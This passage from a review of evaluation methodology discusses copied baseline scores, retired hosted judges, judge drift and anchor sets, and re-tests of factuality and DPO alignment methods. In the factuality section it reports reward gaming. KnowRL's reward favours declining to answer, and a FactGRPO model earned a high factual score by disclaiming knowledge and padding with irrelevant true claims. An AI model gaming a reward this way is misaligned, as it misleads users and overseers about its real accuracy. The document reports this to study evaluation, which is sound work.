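| Score of the untrained model | Gain from random rewards | Gain from true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| about 49, Shao and colleagues | 21 | 29 |
| 64.3, Hochlehnert and colleagues | 6 | 14 |
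| 72.2, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (plain, greedy) | −2 | 6 |

A reader objected to this kind of subtraction in an online discussion of the critique. Only the first row compares two scores from the same harness. Call the harness of Shao and colleagues $A$ and that of Hochlehnert and colleagues $B$, and write $S$ for the untrained model's score and $F$ for the score after training on random rewards. The gain in harness $B$ would be

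$$F_B - S_B = (F_A - S_B) + (F_B - F_A) \approx 6 + (F_B - F_A)$$

Nobody had measured $F_B$. If harness $B$ also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would still be 21 points, and the low starting score would not have weakened the paper's claim.

Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models in one harness would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They defended the figure of 64.3 by citing two other papers that had measured 64.8 and 63.6 for the same model. They said their main point was to ask whether the training improves the model's reasoning, if different test settings alone can raise accuracy.

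There is some indirect evidence that harness $B$ would not add 15 points to every model. A 15-point gain would put the model trained on true rewards at about 93%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The official instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The results of Wu, Zhang and colleagues also show that changing the template can shift a base model's score by 20 points while hardly affecting a trained model's. The missing term $F_B - F_A$ is therefore probably well below 15, though none of these measurements involve the model trained on random rewards.

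The critique supports the conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which the objecting reader also suggested. It does not show that random rewards had no effect. Shao and colleagues warn in their abstract, as revised in February 2026, that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does better in a common harness. The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points over its better starting score of 64.3. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, and results for models trained from it were mixed. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the re-test their three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, all gains of less than one standard error. DeepScaleR,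 trained from the same model, scored 37.0%, a gain of about three standard errors.

### When random rewards seem to work

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why random rewards raised scores for Qwen models but rarely for others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with true rewards but not with random ones.

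In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation. They argue that such training works mainly when the model is already good at the task. They measure how good it already is by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B is strong at mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is weak at it. Both are strong at a set of puzzles called Operation and weak at the logic puzzles in SynLogic.

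| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

True rewards helped in every row. Random rewards helped most on tasks where the model was already strong, although Qwen's gain of 8.7 points on SynLogic doesn't fully fit this pattern. Training on a single example, or only on the model's wrong answers, also worked mainly on those tasks. On SynLogic, neither raised Qwen's score by more than a point.

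The first row is open to the same criticism as the seven papers. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the 57.5% in the row after training on random rewards. The row's starting score of 40.8% is close to the 40.0% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues got with the chat template, so the template may explain the low start.

The Operation puzzles are better evidence against memorization, because neither model could complete any of them word for word, but they don't rule out a problem with the answer format. A model that usually knows the answer but writes it in a form the parser can read in only 27% of attempts would score low on single attempts, yet at least one of eight attempts would be marked correct in $1 - 0.73^8 \approx 92\%$ of cases. A high pass@k can therefore mean that the model is good at the task, that the harness misses many of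 its correct answers, or both.

The question was still open in October 2026, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), partly because the studies use different prompts and models. The prompt used during training can strongly affect results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

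### When a copied score is acceptable

Copying a score from an earlier paper is acceptable if a new run of the same model would give the same score within the noise. That requires the same version of the weights, questions, prompt (including the template and any worked examples), answer extraction and output limit. Temperature and top-p should match too, unless both papers tuned them separately for each model in the same way. Hardware and inference software may differ if both scores are averages over enough runs and the claimed gain is clearly larger than the variation those differences can cause.

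Published results often don't meet these conditions. LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B were both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their papers use almost the same output limit, 3,072 and 3,000 tokens respectively. But for AIME'24, LIMR's developers averaged four runs at a temperature of 0.4, while Oat-Zero's used one greedy run, and each group wrote its own test code. Across the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, the output limit goes as high as 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs ranges from 1 to 64.

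A laboratory can check whether its harness matches an older one by testing public models that have published scores in the older harness. It should test more than one kind of model, because a mismatch may barely change some models' scores. For example, if the older paper used plain text and the laboratory uses the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct would score 82.2% instead of 83.6%, and the laboratory might conclude that the harnesses match. Qwen2.5-Math-7B would score 50.6% instead of 72.2%, which would reveal the mismatch.

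If the test settings differ, a gain counts only if it exceeds the largest drift the difference could cause, as with any changed reference. When a base model was tested with an unknown prompt, that drift can be more than 20 points, so few gains will be large enough.

Researchers have the least reason to copy the score of the untrained model. They already have its weights, since they started training from them, and testing it takes far less compute than the training did. They can run it in the same harness as the trained model, try the plausible prompts on both and compare the best score of each. If they also publish every answer from both models, as Chandak and colleagues ask, readers can apply a different parser without the weights. Readers would still need the trained model to try a different prompt or a higher output limit.

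## Hosted models and judges that are updated or withdrawn

A laboratory can retest an open model at any time because it has the weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users can only send it prompts and receive answers. If the provider changes the model or switches it off, researchers may lose a reference method, a judge, or both.

Updates and withdrawals can disrupt a baseline in three ways. The provider may redirect a model's name to a different model, so a rerun no longer tests the original. It may shut down a snapshot, a dated version that it had promised not to change, so nobody can rerun it. Or the judge may change, so old and new scores are not measured the same way.

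### Names and snapshots

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, identifies "gpt-4-0613" as a snapshot and "gpt-4" as an alias that points to it. A paper that reports using "gpt-4" identifies the model only if readers can find out which snapshot the alias pointed to at the time.

A hosted model can change a lot while keeping the same name. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave GPT models the same task repeatedly over 18 months. The models had to predict a material's bandgap, an electrical property measured in electronvolts (eV), from its chemical formula.

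| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |
| a fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |

They trace the 43% to OpenAI's change to GPT-4o on November 20, 2024. The 43% amounts to about 0.8 eV, more than the 0.6 eV difference between the average errors of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the date of the test could matter more than the choice between these two models. The smaller deviations may be partly noise, since the models' answers involved some random sampling.

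A snapshot avoids this problem until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks.

Providers can retire a hosted model before a paper that used it is published. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,931 uses of named models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used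 it came out after its retirement. These figures count retirements rather than failed replications, and a paper that published all its model outputs would be less affected than one that published only averages.

For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested a set of models on one hosting service, finishing on June 11, 2026. By August 17, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

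These were open models, so anyone with a copy of the weights could still run them after the service withdrew access. However, Sarkar could not verify which weights the service had used, so a new run with a model of the same name might not match the old one.

### What AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard need from a live model

Two popular tests of alignment methods, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, use hosted models both as the reference and as the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first works. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and for each one the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference model's. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the reference would score 50% against itself.

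*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from real conversations. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own solution and then compares two models' answers on a five-step scale. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, the judge does this twice with the answers in opposite order, making 1,000 judgments per tested model.

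| Part of the test | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | After a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | still usable |
| Reference answers | from gpt-4-1106-preview | from gpt-4-0314 | still usable as stored text |
| Judge | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | old verdicts remain, but no new ones are possible |
| Tested model's answers | from each laboratory | from each laboratory | usable if the laboratory saved them |

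The reference model can therefore be withdrawn without harming either test, unless someone needs its answers to new prompts. The judge has to be available for every new method.

Storing the reference answers also protects them from accidental changes. When Dubois and colleagues asked gpt-4-1106-preview to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Since the two win rates in a comparison add up to 100%, the standard answers would score 77.1% against the concise reference and 35.7% against the detailed one. If a laboratory regenerated the reference answers with a slightly different instruction, every method's score could move by many points.

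To reduce this effect, AlpacaEval 2.0 also reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. With this correction, the score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions.

OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 on March 26, 2026. Its list includes gpt-4-1106-preview, the judge in both tests, under past shutdowns with the date March 26, 2026, and under upcoming shutdowns with the date October 23, 2026. The second entry is part of an announcement from April 22, 2026, which would make little sense if the model had already been gone for a month, but the list includes no explanation for the contradiction. Whichever date is right, laboratories cannot count on this judge for new comparisons, although OpenAI says some developers may be able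 to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

Researchers were using these models until shortly before the March date. In February, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented HyPO, a variant of DPO, and compared it with eight other methods on both tests. The comparison is internally consistent because one judge scored all nine methods. Once that judge is no longer available, anyone who wants to add a tenth method will have to rescore the other nine with a new judge.

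### How the reference changes the size of a gap

Both tests turn the judge's choices into scores with a logistic formula. In its simplest form, each method $m$ has a strength $\theta_m$, the reference $b$ has a strength $\theta_b$, and the expected win rate is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \theta_b)}}$$

AlpacaEval 2.0 adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction, which the following examples leave out.

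Suppose that method A has a strength of 1 and method B a strength of 0.5. Their win rates depend on the reference, although nothing about the methods changes. (The gaps come from unrounded win rates.)

| Strength of the reference | Method A | Method B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 2.8 points |
| 0 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 10.9 points |
| 0.75 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 points |
| 3 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.3 points |

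Near a win rate of $p$, a small difference in strength $d$ changes the win rate by about $p(1-p)\,d$. The change is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Gains of 11 points and 3 points, reported in two papers with different starting win rates, may therefore reflect the same improvement in strength.

This happens in real results too. On Arena-Hard, Yuan and colleagues report 13.9% for HyPO and 7.9% for DPO when they start from a base version of Mistral-7B, a gap of 6.0 points. With the instruction-tuned version, the scores are 25.2% and 15.4%, a gap of 9.8 points. Solving the formula for the difference in strength gives

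$$\theta_m - \theta_b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and subtracting one method's value from the other's removes the reference. HyPO's lead is then 0.63 for the base version and 0.62 for the instruction-tuned one. The second gap looks larger only because both scores are closer to 50%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced the first version's reference model, OpenAI's early text-davinci-003, with the much stronger gpt-4-1106-preview. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), a study of ways to improve training data, kept its AlpacaEval 2.0 results out of the main text because the win rates were too close together to separate the methods. The formula predicts such close win rates when weak models are compared with a strong reference.

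A poorly matched reference also makes real differences harder to detect. As win rates approach 0% or 100%, their noise shrinks, but the gap between two methods' win rates shrinks faster. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons is an independent win or loss, the gap between methods A and B is 4.7 standard errors with a reference of strength 0 and 2.4 with a reference of strength −2.

Researchers can use fitted strengths to convert old results to a new reference. Dubois and colleagues use them to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard. For example, against gpt-4-1106-preview, Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4% and Mistral Large scored 32.7%. By the simple formula, Opus should win about 58% of direct comparisons with Mistral Large. This assumes that one number per model describes the judge's choices well, which would be false if the judge favoured A over B, B over C and C over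 A. The conversion also works only for results from the same judge.

### Different judges, same answers

Switching judges can change both the models' scores and the gaps between them. Dubois and colleagues used three models as judges on AlpacaEval, always with gpt-4-1106-preview as the reference. Each row shows the win rates one judge gave to four tested models.

| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-4-0613 | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Opus |
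|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Large | 28.9% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but Mistral Large's lead over gpt-4-0613 is 2.5 points with the first judge, 7.7 with the second and 11.2 with the third. Mixing judges can reverse the order. A paper that copied the 32.7% that GPT-4 Turbo gave Mistral Large, but used Mistral Large to judge gpt-4-0613, would report 34.3% for gpt-4-0613 and conclude that it was the better model.

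The judges must be applying different criteria to cause such differences, because a judge that was only harsher would be equally harsh to both answers in a side-by-side comparison. Part of the difference comes from a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. As a judge, Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, although it also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo 9.6 points higher.

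### Toxicity scores that changed without notice

Researchers studying toxic text had to deal with a changing scorer before language-model judges became common. Many used Google's Perspective API, a free hosted classifier that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Google retrained it from time to time, did not announce every update, and gave users no way to call an old version.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this had affected published results by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence beginnings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them with toxic text. The scores published in 2020 classified 21,744 of these beginnings as toxic. In February 2023, the same tool classified 11,676 as toxic.

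The updates also affected comparisons between methods. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, took competing methods' scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's stored texts a few months after publication, its main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Comparing the new figure with the competitors' old scores would have made UDDIA look almost 10 points better because of drift alone. After they rescored every method, UDDIA did slightly worse relative to the others on this measure than it had in the original comparison.

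HELM, a public comparison of language models, scored each model when adding it to the comparison. When HELM was about six months old, rescoring the stored answers of its 37 models changed the toxicity scores of 13 and led to 24 changes in rank. The least toxic model ranks first, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its score stayed at 0.096.

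### Five judge upgrades in essay scoring

Language-model judges that score each answer separately, instead of comparing two answers, can also differ in severity (how low or high they score on average). Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this in August 2026 with 12 judges from four companies and 2,377 student essays. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 essays in English. Each judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

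On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet the correlation between judge and human scores was similar for all twelve judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because it stays the same when a judge takes 100 points off every essay. Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces the noise but not the severity.

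Trained people seem to differ far less than the judges do, based on the English essays. The two human raters of each set differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the judges spread over 15% to 33% of it.

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the two models differed in severity by more than chance could explain. Sunkavalli also measured each judge's agreement with the human scores using a weighted kappa.

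| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

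Suppose a laboratory scored its reference method with Nova Lite and an equally good new method with Nova 2 Lite. The new method would seem to be 125 points better. If the laboratory used Sonnet 4.5 for the reference method and Sonnet 4.6 for the new one, the new method would seem to be 133 points worse. The changes go in different directions, even within one company's models, so nobody could predict the next change from the last.

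Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which an upgrade would change severity but shift agreement with people by no more than 0.02, so a laboratory that checked only agreement would not notice. The data refuted this hypothesis, since none of the five pairs met the condition. In four of them, the interval for the change in agreement excludes zero. The Opus pair's interval barely excludes it, and a change that small would be easy to miss in practice.

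All five pairs are openly named versions, so the study doesn't show how often providers change a model without changing its name. To catch such changes, Sunkavalli had each judge score the same 12 essays at intervals during data collection. Sunkavalli found no change in behaviour, but discovered through these checks that the hosting platform had cut off access to Sonnet 4 mid-study.

Changing the wording of the task can also change a judge's scores. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the average scores of some judges moved by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the scoring instructions hardly changed the ranking of judges from lenient to harsh in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English.

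### Detecting and correcting a shift with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of items that a laboratory rescores at intervals, or scores with both the old and the new judge, to check whether the scoring has changed. Because the items stay the same, differences in quality between them cancel out. The change in each item's score varies around the average shift $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma_d$.

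For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, it must again be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.8\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

items. This is half the number of runs per method in the earlier formula for comparing two methods, because only one set of differences adds noise. In the essay study, $\sigma_d$ was between 47 and 104 points. With the lowest value, the 19-point shift between the Opus versions would take about 48 essays. With the highest, the 133-point shift would take about five.

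Sunkavalli tested this by drawing anchor sets repeatedly from the collected scores. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, and 100 were enough to detect the Opus shift 99% of the time. Tracking agreement with people was less efficient. It detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it doesn't measure a shift's size or direction.

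Researchers can correct for a change of judge by using anchor items that people have also scored. When the same essays are scored by Sonnet 4.5 and then by Sonnet 4.6, the average appears to fall by 133 points. Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores by its average distance from the human scores on 100 anchor essays, which reduced the false drop to 0.1 points on average. A single correction has a standard error of 6.6 points, so it can easily be off by 13. Even after correction, a laboratory that measured a 10-point gain across the upgrade could not be sure that its new method was better.

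The correction works much better for averages than for single essays. Across the panel, the typical error for one essay fell only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error matters less when researchers compare the average scores of two methods.

A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the answer, which is a more serious problem for such comparisons. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively harsher on good essays than on weak ones. On one set they were relatively kinder to good essays, and on the other there was no clear pattern. A correction estimated from mediocre answers may therefore be wrong for a new method that writes excellent ones. An anchor set is safer if it is built from answers by the methods under comparison, over the full range of quality.

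Sunkavalli added the anchor experiments after finalizing the original plan, and they cover only essays on one hosting platform. The numbers of anchor items may not apply to other tasks, but the same calculation can be used for them.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest precaution is to store every raw answer and verdict, with the date. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could recompute most of the analyses after the models became unavailable. But stored outputs are not enough when a new question requires running the model again. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had described the DeepSeek models as inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the real cause was a 60-second time limit in the test software, but could not check this because the hosting service had withdrawn the models. Any hosted model used as a reference method could become unavailable for new tests in the same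 way, which is one argument against choosing closed models as baselines.

An open-weight judge removes the risk of a shutdown, since anyone can keep a copy, but its verdicts, like any model's, can still vary slightly with hardware and batch size. It may also be a worse judge than a hosted model. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation was 0.93 with gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge, 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with the open-weight Llama 3 70B. Newer open models may well do better than Llama 3 70B, which dates from 2024, but a laboratory would have to check a model's verdicts against human judgments before relying on it.

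Using two judges offers some protection. Li and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.97 by combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, which also reduced the bias towards OpenAI's models. Both judges are hosted, so the combination is lost when either is withdrawn. *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of DPO variants, scored its models with both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. If the closed judge is withdrawn, researchers can still use the open one to compare later methods with the old ones.

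Scoring all methods again with one judge is the most reliable way to compare them, because it leaves no drift to estimate. It is also cheap if the methods' answers still exist. Li and colleagues put the cost at about $20 per model for Arena-Hard and $10 for AlpacaEval in 2024, so adding a tenth method to HyPO's comparison would cost a few hundred dollars at those prices. If a laboratory has lost an old method's answers but still has its weights, it can generate new answers. If it has neither, it should treat the old score as not comparable, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for toxicity results whose texts were not published.

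Rescoring with a new judge measures how the methods compare according to that judge, as in the re-test of the factuality method FLAME, which used a substitute judge. It does not reproduce the original result. If the new judge reverses an old ranking, only human judgments of the same answers can help decide which ranking is right.

An anchor set gives a less certain comparison than rescoring, but it can make old scores comparable with new ones when the original answers are lost. It requires the old judge's verdicts on the anchor items, which nobody can collect after the judge is shut down. A laboratory that learns of a shutdown should therefore run the old and new judges on the same anchor set during the notice period. OpenAI's current rules don't guarantee a fixed notice period for preview models such as gpt-4-1106-preview, so it is safer to collect such a judge's verdicts as soon as the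 anchor set exists.

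## Alignment methods re-tested against a common reference

Rerunning every method from the same starting model, with the same test and judge, removes most of the drift between papers. Researchers did this in 2026 for several groups of alignment methods, and few of the methods beat a simple reference.

### Five factuality methods in their own set-ups

The largest of these re-tests by training effort covers the five factuality methods that Amatya and colleagues examined in October 2026. Each method rewards a model for accuracy but defines the reward differently.

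| Method | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| FLAME | answers in which evidence supports a large share of the claims |
| FactAlign | whole answers and single sentences that a fact-checking program rates well |
| KnowRL | correct short answers, with a smaller reward for declining to answer |
| FactGRPO | long answers with many supported claims |
| FAITH | answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows |

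Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method as its paper describes it, using released code, data and weights where these existed.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | accuracy of biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | win rate against ordinary SFT and DPO | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained | change in F1 score | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released weights | accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92 → 4.56 | 2.00 → 5.71 |
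| FactGRPO | precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH, without its last stage | change in precision | +1.20 | +0.33 |

The fact-checking set-up also changed in the reproduction, so the first row is weaker evidence of success than it looks. The plain SFT model scored 53.9, compared with 44.7 in the original paper. FLAME's lead over ordinary SFT and DPO was 2.6 points, less than half the published 5.6.

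KnowRL's result held up only because its accuracy measure leaves out questions that the model declines to answer. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right (2.0%). After training, it attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%). The reward encourages declining, since a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, an attempt earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, so declining earns more whenever $p$ is below 2/3.

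FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points when Amatya and colleagues tested both. They also retrained FactAlign from a smaller starting model without the general-purpose training data, and that model got worse. The original paper had also reported a small drop without that data. The released model therefore seems better than its starting model, but the gain may depend more on the general-purpose data than on the training objective.

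### What FLAME's lower win rate means

FLAME's developers claimed that training for accuracy made the model no less helpful, reporting that it won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with a model trained by ordinary SFT and DPO. In their replication, Amatya and colleagues got 37.7%, or 38.6% after correcting for answer length. They had to replace both reward models used in training, which were unreleased, and they used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original judge.

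Write $F$ for the original pair of models (FLAME and its opponent) and $F'$ for the rebuilt pair, and let $W$ be FLAME's win rate under the old or the new judge. Then

$$\underbrace{W_{\text{new}}(F') - W_{\text{old}}(F)}_{-13.5} = \underbrace{W_{\text{new}}(F') - W_{\text{new}}(F)}_{\text{different training}} + \underbrace{W_{\text{new}}(F) - W_{\text{old}}(F)}_{\text{different judge}}$$

This has the same structure as a gain over a copied score. Separating the two causes requires $W_{\text{new}}(F)$, which can't be measured without the original models or their stored answers, and FLAME's developers released neither code nor weights. The original claim may have been wrong, the substitute reward models may have trained FLAME badly, or the new judge may rate its answers lower. Amatya and colleagues also rebuilt the opponent model, and a stronger opponent would lower FLAME's win rate even if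 FLAME were as good as before.

With only one training run, chance could also explain part of the shortfall. The 37.7% result casts doubt on the helpfulness claim but doesn't refute it.

### The same five methods from one starting model

For the second part of the study, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of the five methods, using LoRA and the data and hyperparameters from each method's paper. They tested the resulting models on four datasets. Two contain short questions: 1,000 from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. The other two ask for long answers, 495 of them biographies and 253 of them responses to fact-seeking instructions. GPT-4o graded the short answers. For the long ones, the program VeriScore extracted the factual claims and checked each against web search results.

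| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | TruthfulQA, declined | Supported claims per biography | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 41.6% | 10.8% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.8% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.1% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 12.4% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 36.8% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 2.9% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

With two exceptions, no method significantly outperformed the untrained model on any dataset. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18.5 points and FAITH lost 24.6. Both losses remained large when an open-weight model, rather than GPT-4o, graded the answers.

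The losses came from the supervised stage, before any training on rewards. After that stage alone, FactGRPO scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH scored 16.5%. FAITH's supervised data consist of very short reference answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. Anyone who compared only the finished models with the untrained one would have attributed the losses to the wrong part of the method.

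Both exceptions appeared in the biographies, after Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were true but irrelevant. Such claims are common. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93, out of a maximum just under 1, on the factual part of the FactGRPO reward.

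The first exception is FAITH, with 37.2% of its claims both supported and relevant, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model. This is an artifact of answers that contain less than one claim on average. The second is a small gain for FactGRPO on a score that also takes the number of claims into account. If an answer contains $T$ claims and $S$ of them count as correct, the score is the harmonic mean of

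$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of correct claims that earns full marks for completeness. FactGRPO scored 0.342 and the untrained model 0.325, with $K$ set to 20.

$K$ was set to 20, the median number of claims among the models in an earlier round of testing. Adding the final FactGRPO model to the pool raises the median to 23, and the gain is no longer significant at that value. Amatya and colleagues kept $K$ at 20 because recalculating it for every comparison would make each model's score depend on which other models were included.

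The common test could have missed small improvements. Between FactGRPO's supervised stage and its finished model, 80 TruthfulQA answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If another method changes as many answers, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{80}/817$, or 1.1 points, and the test will usually miss a gain below 3 points. FactAlign's lead of 1.9 points could therefore be real, or it could come from a lucky training run, since each method was trained only once.

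Using each paper's own hyperparameters may have disadvantaged some methods. The FactGRPO paper used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues kept this rate for LoRA. In the re-test of twenty LoRA variants, plain LoRA scored at that rate more than 20 points below its peak. The re-test involved a different kind of training, but too low a rate would explain why FactGRPO's reward hardly rose in 400 steps.

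### Variants of DPO with five seeds each

Unlike the factuality comparison, Li's March 2026 study used multiple random seeds. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All 100 runs used the same data, optimizer and training code.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | $p$-value |
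|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

A $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, ORPO and DPOP beat plain DPO. But in 19 independent comparisons of equally good methods, the chance of at least one $p$-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse.

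### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

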